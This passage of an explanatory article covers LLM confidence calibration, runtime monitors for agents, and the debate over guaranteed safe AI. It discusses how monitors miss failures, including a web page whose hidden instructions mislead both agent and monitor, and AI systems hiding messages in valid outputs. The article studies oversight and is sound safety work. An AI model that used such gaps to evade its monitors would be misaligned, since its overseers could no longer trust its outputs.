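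where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. With shares of 84% and 16%, *d′* is about 2. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence. For positive and negative sentences, the evidence follows two bell curves whose centres are *d′* apart. The model answers according to the side of a cut-off on which the evidence falls, and its confidence should grow with the distance from the cut-off.

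When the curves are far apart, most right answers lie far from the cut-off and most wrong ones lie close to it, so confidence separates them easily. With a neutral cut-off, an ideal self-assessor, which makes perfect use of its evidence, has an AUROC of about 0.66 when *d′* is 1 (69% of answers right) and about 0.90 when *d′* is 3 (93% right).

Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d′* gives the M-ratio, Fleming and Lau's preferred comparison with an ideal observer. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers.

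Servajean and Servajean gave three models 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task and asked for an answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The tasks were judging a sentence's sentiment, telling spoken from written sentences, and detecting whether a "the" had been deleted.

| Task | GPT-5: AUROC | GPT-5: M-ratio | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: AUROC | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: M-ratio | Mistral-Medium-2508: AUROC | Mistral-Medium-2508: M-ratio |
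|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Spoken or written | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

GPT-5's AUROC varied considerably between tasks, but its M-ratio did not change significantly. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the task with spoken and written sentences.

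An operator still needs the AUROC, or preferably the error rates, to know how many errors a threshold will catch. The M-ratio helps the operator decide what to improve. With an M-ratio of 0.86, better confidence ratings based on the same evidence could add little, so improving the model's skill would probably help more.

The M-ratio suits two-choice tasks and depends on the assumed bell curves. Some recent studies have questioned whether it is fully independent of skill. A high M-ratio doesn't show that a model represents its own state, because the model could be giving low confidence ratings to sentences that any competent reader could identify as ambiguous. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about genuine self-monitoring.

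### Confidence over a whole agent run

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models' token probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But in Ackerman's tests of models released in 2024 and 2025, the probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Moran and Whiting cite research that found models' stated confidence was systematically too high across providers.

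Agents add further difficulties because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of success and the task needs all ten, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, but its confidence in the last step may still be 95%. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, therefore use the whole run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), works in three steps:

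1. It records the log-probability of every token the agent generates.
2. It computes 48 features from these records. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how stable it is within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the size of the run.
3. A logistic regression, trained on runs marked as successes or failures, turns a weighted sum of the features into a score between 0 and 1. A reduced version drops the less useful features.

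Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks with six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows expected calibration error, then AUROC, on three of the benchmarks. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of very hard expert questions.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
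| Last step after temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

Stated confidence and unscaled token probabilities were far too high on the hard benchmarks. HTC reduced the calibration error on HLE from 66 points to 3, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of that reduction came from lowering confidence overall, which a constant score equal to the success rate would also have done. HTC improved the separation of successful and failed runs more on GPQA. A Gemini model graded the runs and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so a calibration error of 3 points is a more precise measure of agreement with that model than with the truth.

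A model's text can also contain useful signals that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on the question and on features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it used words like "maybe" and "stuck". For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the model's own yes replies. Unlike the model, though, the classifier had learned from answers marked right or wrong.

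### Transfer to new domains

Stated confidence and token probabilities need no training, so an operator can use them on any task, provided the model exposes the probabilities. However, the results on SimpleQA and HLE show that the same score can be 12 points off in one domain and 66 in another. Trained scores may also rely on patterns that don't occur in other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the reduced version of HTC on some benchmarks and applied it to others without retraining. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and GAIA's tasks require planning and tools.

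| Trained on | Applied to | Calibration error (if trained on the target) | AUROC (if trained on the target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 (0.048) | 0.792 (0.816) |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| The seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

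Training on several benchmarks gave good calibration on GAIA, though the AUROC was a modest 0.647. There is less evidence about probes on internal activations. The hallucination probe mentioned earlier was trained and tested on the same benchmark.

When the score was trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, it ranked runs as well as a score trained on HLE, but its confidence was off by 50 points. An operator could keep the ranking and use graded runs from the new domain to set a new threshold. When the score was trained on SimpleQA and tested on GPQA, the ranking got worse too, which a new threshold cannot fix.

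## Why a verified monitor does not make a verified agent

An operator with a proof about a monitor usually wants to conclude something about the agent, namely that its mistakes will not cause harm. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The monitor meets its specification.
2. The specification covers the failures that matter.
3. Conditions in use match those of the proof.
4. The monitor's signal carries information about the model's errors.
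5. The response to an alarm prevents the harm.

A proof about the monitor's code establishes only the first. Each of the five can fail while the other four hold.

### One failure at a time

In the harness with the test `score < 0.6`, only the code was at fault. The rule was sensible, the NaN score was a good warning sign, and referring the task to a person would have prevented the harm, but the program delivered the answer instead. Formal proof is good at finding this kind of fault.

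*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a case in which a monitor missed failures because of its specification. Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, with a monitor generated from a formal rule. The rule requires the detector's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any object it classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres. In 100 scenarios with difficult conditions such as rain, fog and glare, the detector failed in 31 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently gave a pedestrian another label, such as "statue". The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so Yang and Wang call these misses a specification gap rather than a monitor failure.

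Another suggested rule is that a real pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". The simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a monitor in a real car doesn't, so it could not check this rule as written.

Deploying a system can change the conditions it operates in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. That is good evidence of a low failure rate, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A certificate for the car's monitor could become invalid for the same reason, even if nobody changed the monitor or the car.

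An uninformative signal is harder to notice. Suppose a monitor flags an answer whenever fewer than four of five samples agree, and a person checks every flagged answer. If the model learned a wrong drug dosage in training, it may give the same wrong dosage all five times, and the monitor won't flag it. The rule is meant to catch every kind of error, but agreement between samples carries no information about this one.

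Some specifications already require the monitor's signal to be informative. A monitor with an uninformative signal flags right and wrong answers equally often, so it cannot keep both its false alarm rate and its missed detection rate below 10%. A certificate that the monitor keeps both rates below 10% therefore implies that its signal is informative, but a proof about the harness does not.

Finally, a correct alarm may come too late. If an agent emails a customer's file to the wrong address, a flag one second later can't undo the disclosure. Stopping the agent can also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

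*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of that paper's authors, describes a design for handling this, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple baseline controller. The verifier only has to show that the baseline could still recover if it took over, not that the advanced controller is always safe. The baseline takes over at the next step if two more steps would lead to a state from which it could not recover. A comparable rule for an LLM agent would let it draft an email but not send it until the monitor had finished. If the planned response to a flag is to correct the answer, the operator also needs a better answer, which even an accurate flag doesn't supply.

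### Failures that nobody tested for

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the types of failure that evaluators tested it on. These types make up 70% of failures in use, and the monitor catches none of the rest. Its detection rate in use is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 63%

If an agent gets 200 of 1,000 tasks wrong, the monitor misses 74 of the wrong answers, rather than the 20 expected from the test result. Detecting every failure of the tested types would raise the overall detection rate only to 70%. Extending the tests and the monitor to half of the remaining failures, with the same 90% detection rate, would raise it to 76.5%.

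The 70% figure depends on what goes wrong in use, so a proof about the monitor cannot supply it. Evaluators can estimate it by having people check a random sample of the answers the monitor let through. Nobody has to list the possible types of failure in advance.

Yang and Wang's detection rate of 29 out of 31 (93.5%) needs similar caution. Its exact binomial 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 99%, and that interval applies only to scenarios like the ones they tested. They designed those scenarios to probe known weaknesses of such detectors, so the rate doesn't measure how often a car on a real road would encounter an unknown weakness.

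### When the model and its monitor fail together

A model gets 10% of tasks wrong, and on 10% of tasks its monitor would let a wrong answer through. If the two failures are independent, both occur on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of tasks. If they always occur on the same tasks, the joint failure rate is 10% and the monitor catches nothing. For a correlation ρ between these extremes,

P(both fail) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

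A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, which means that the monitor misses 37% of the model's errors instead of 10%.

Safety engineers often multiply the failure rates of redundant components. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*. If the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². They mention object detection using sensors with different physical weaknesses, such as cameras and radar.

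A model that checks its own answers has no such advantage. The false belief that produced a wrong answer may also make the answer look right on review. A second model may share the belief if it learned from similar text, and the models compared in the previous section tended to fail the same factual questions. An agent and its monitor can also fail together because they read the same input. For example, a web page containing hidden instructions may mislead both.

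Evaluators may be tempted to assume that components fail independently because this greatly reduces the testing needed. If a component passes 29 tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10%. If two components each pass 29 tests and their failures are assumed to be independent, evaluators can be at least 90% confident that both fail together in less than 1% of cases. Without that assumption, they have to test for joint failures directly, and they need 299 cases without one to be 95% confident of the same limit.

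### Combining proofs about components

Engineers rarely prove a large system correct in one piece. They often use assume-guarantee reasoning, which gives each component a contract. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. In its simplest form, the rule for combining two components is:

if ⟨true⟩ M ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ H ⟨G⟩, then M and H together guarantee G

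"True" means that M needs no assumption. For example, M might be a currency converter that never outputs a negative amount, and H might be an account program that never lowers the balance if incoming amounts aren't negative. An engineer can prove each contract separately and conclude that the balance never falls.

Let H be the agent's harness, G the statement that no wrong answer reaches the user, and A the assumption that every wrong answer scores below 0.6. Then ⟨A⟩ H ⟨G⟩ is easy to prove, because the repaired harness emits only answers that score at least 0.6.

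The missing part is a proof of ⟨true⟩ M ⟨A⟩, where M is the language model together with the monitor that scores it. For open-ended tasks, nobody can prove this contract, or even state it formally without a definition of "wrong". The guarantees available for a language model are trivial, such as that its output is a string of limited length. The proof about the harness loop needed no more than this kind of guarantee, so it could establish only which scores the harness accepts.

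Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification. They point to work by Seshia and colleagues on automatically inferring the contracts between components, and they recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For a self-driving car, for instance, a collision is much easier to define than correct object detection. A proof that the car avoids collisions would still need some assumption about the detector, perhaps that it never misses an object for more than half a second.

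A statistical certificate can replace the missing proof. If A holds on 99% of tasks from a given source, then G holds on at least 99% of them. The guarantee weakens quickly over a run with many steps. If each step has at most a 1% chance of failing, given that all earlier steps succeeded, then a 50-step run has at least a 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 60%, of finishing without a failure. The guarantee also depends on the certificate's assumptions about the data, which can fail when an agent's earlier actions change the inputs to its later steps.

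### Verifying a model of the agent's behaviour

If no one can specify the language model, an engineer can describe how the agent has behaved so far and verify that description. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, does this while the agent is running:

1. A developer defines a list of states, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug", and a list of actions, which correspond to tool calls.
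2. AgentGuard records each step from one state to the next and estimates its probability from the observed frequencies.
3. The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent picks an action and chance determines the next state.
4. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, calculates quantities such as the probability of reaching a fix. AgentGuard can raise an alarm if a value crosses a threshold.

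Suppose a repair agent works on 100 bugs and makes 200 attempts. Fifty attempts succeed. After 100 of the failed attempts the agent tries again, and after the other 50 it gives up. The probability *p* that the agent eventually fixes a bug satisfies *p* = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so *p* is 50%. This matches the record of 50 bugs fixed out of 100.

Now suppose the agent fixed 50 easy bugs on the first attempt and failed three times on each of the other 50. After one failed attempt, the learned model still gives a 50% chance of success, but the true chance is zero. The model uses the same state for all attempts, so it cannot distinguish the first from the third. A developer could add states, but would have to know which distinctions matter. Koohestani lists the reliance on hand-defined states as a limitation.

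Koohestani suggests using P_max to predict the likelihood of a fix, but this prediction can be too high, because in a Markov decision process P_max is the probability of a fix if the agent always picks the best action. Suppose that searching the code leads to a fix 80% of the time and looking for similar function calls does so 40% of the time. P_max is then 80%, but an agent that searches the code three times out of four and looks for similar calls otherwise succeeds only 70% of the time.

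An action that has never occurred gets an estimated probability of zero. After 100 runs in which no agent deleted a database, the true rate of deletions could still be almost 3%. Koohestani accepts that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths that nobody has observed.

The proof of concept connects AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an existing LLM agent that uses 14 tools to fix bugs. It shows that developers can add this kind of analysis to an agent with little extra code. Koohestani does not report how accurate the predictions were.

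### Checkable outputs and handoffs to people

Another way to narrow the gap is to restrict the agent to outputs that a program can check, as EG-VAR does for questions about tables. A sound checker then replaces the confidence score, so the agent no longer needs an informative signal about its own errors, but the specification still has to express what users want.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an even stricter rule for AI systems that might hide messages or harmful effects in valid outputs. The verifier would accept an answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, whereas a choice among 1,024 acceptable answers could convey ten. But a summary or a travel plan has many acceptable versions, so this rule would exclude much of what people use agents for.

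A separate monitor can also hand difficult tasks to a person. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, tested this with a low-code agent, which people with little programming experience can build. The monitor hands over a task if the agent keeps repeating the same call, a step takes too long, or the task seems too complex. The person receives a summary of what the agent was trying to do.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
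|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 517 |
| Successes | 388 (75.8%) | 432 (83.6%) |
| Failures | 124 | 85 |
| Handoffs | 0 | 3 |
| Average duration | 10 microseconds | 123 microseconds |

Xu credits the monitor with the higher success rate, but handoffs can't explain the difference. Only one of the three handoffs counted as a success, and without it the rate would still have been 83.4%. If the runs were independent, the difference between the two groups is also unlikely to be due to chance, so it probably has another cause, which the published figures don't show.

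A 10-microsecond run is also far too short to include a call to a language model, which suggests that the agent was simulated. Xu acknowledges that the study tested only one predefined failure mode.

An engineer could easily prove that a harness never allows an agent more than three identical calls in a row before handing the task to a person. But an agent that fails with a different call each time would never trigger this rule. The proof also doesn't show that the person who takes over will have enough time and knowledge to finish the task.

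### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that also cover an AI system's effects on the world. They propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in safety-critical systems, because testers may overlook serious failures and conditions change.

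In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds also says that the weights of even a small language model are intractable to verify. The objection about weights is weaker against versions of the proposal that check each output, since these treat the AI system as a black box.

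In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only faults in the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

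*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an inexact world model can still support a guarantee if it is sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that could really happen. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature stays below 50, not its exact value.

The dispute over dangerous DNA shows what this would involve. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. According to the reply, a verifier would only have to show that none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the larger screening system built on it is, by the reply's own account, beyond current capabilities.

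The reply is right that a guarantee doesn't need exact predictions, but a world model can be too cautious to be useful. A model that assumes people might do anything is more likely to be sound, but under such a model almost any action by the AI system could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. A narrower model lets the verifier approve more actions but requires evidence that people behave as the model assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but operators still need evidence that those assumptions hold.

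The proposal also includes a runtime monitor that detects when observations depart from the world model, so that a backup system can take over. Arguing that this monitor keeps the system safe requires the same five premises as before.

The two sides disagree less about language models. The reply concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

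The main research programme behind the proposal has moved towards software as well. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

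*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for formal modelling and verification. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified software components, including some on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks. Later applications may include control systems in which a certificate covers the main controller, the runtime monitor and the backup controller together.

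Ammann expects AI systems to produce proofs on a much larger scale, which would leave people to judge the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is therefore also funding tools to help people audit both.
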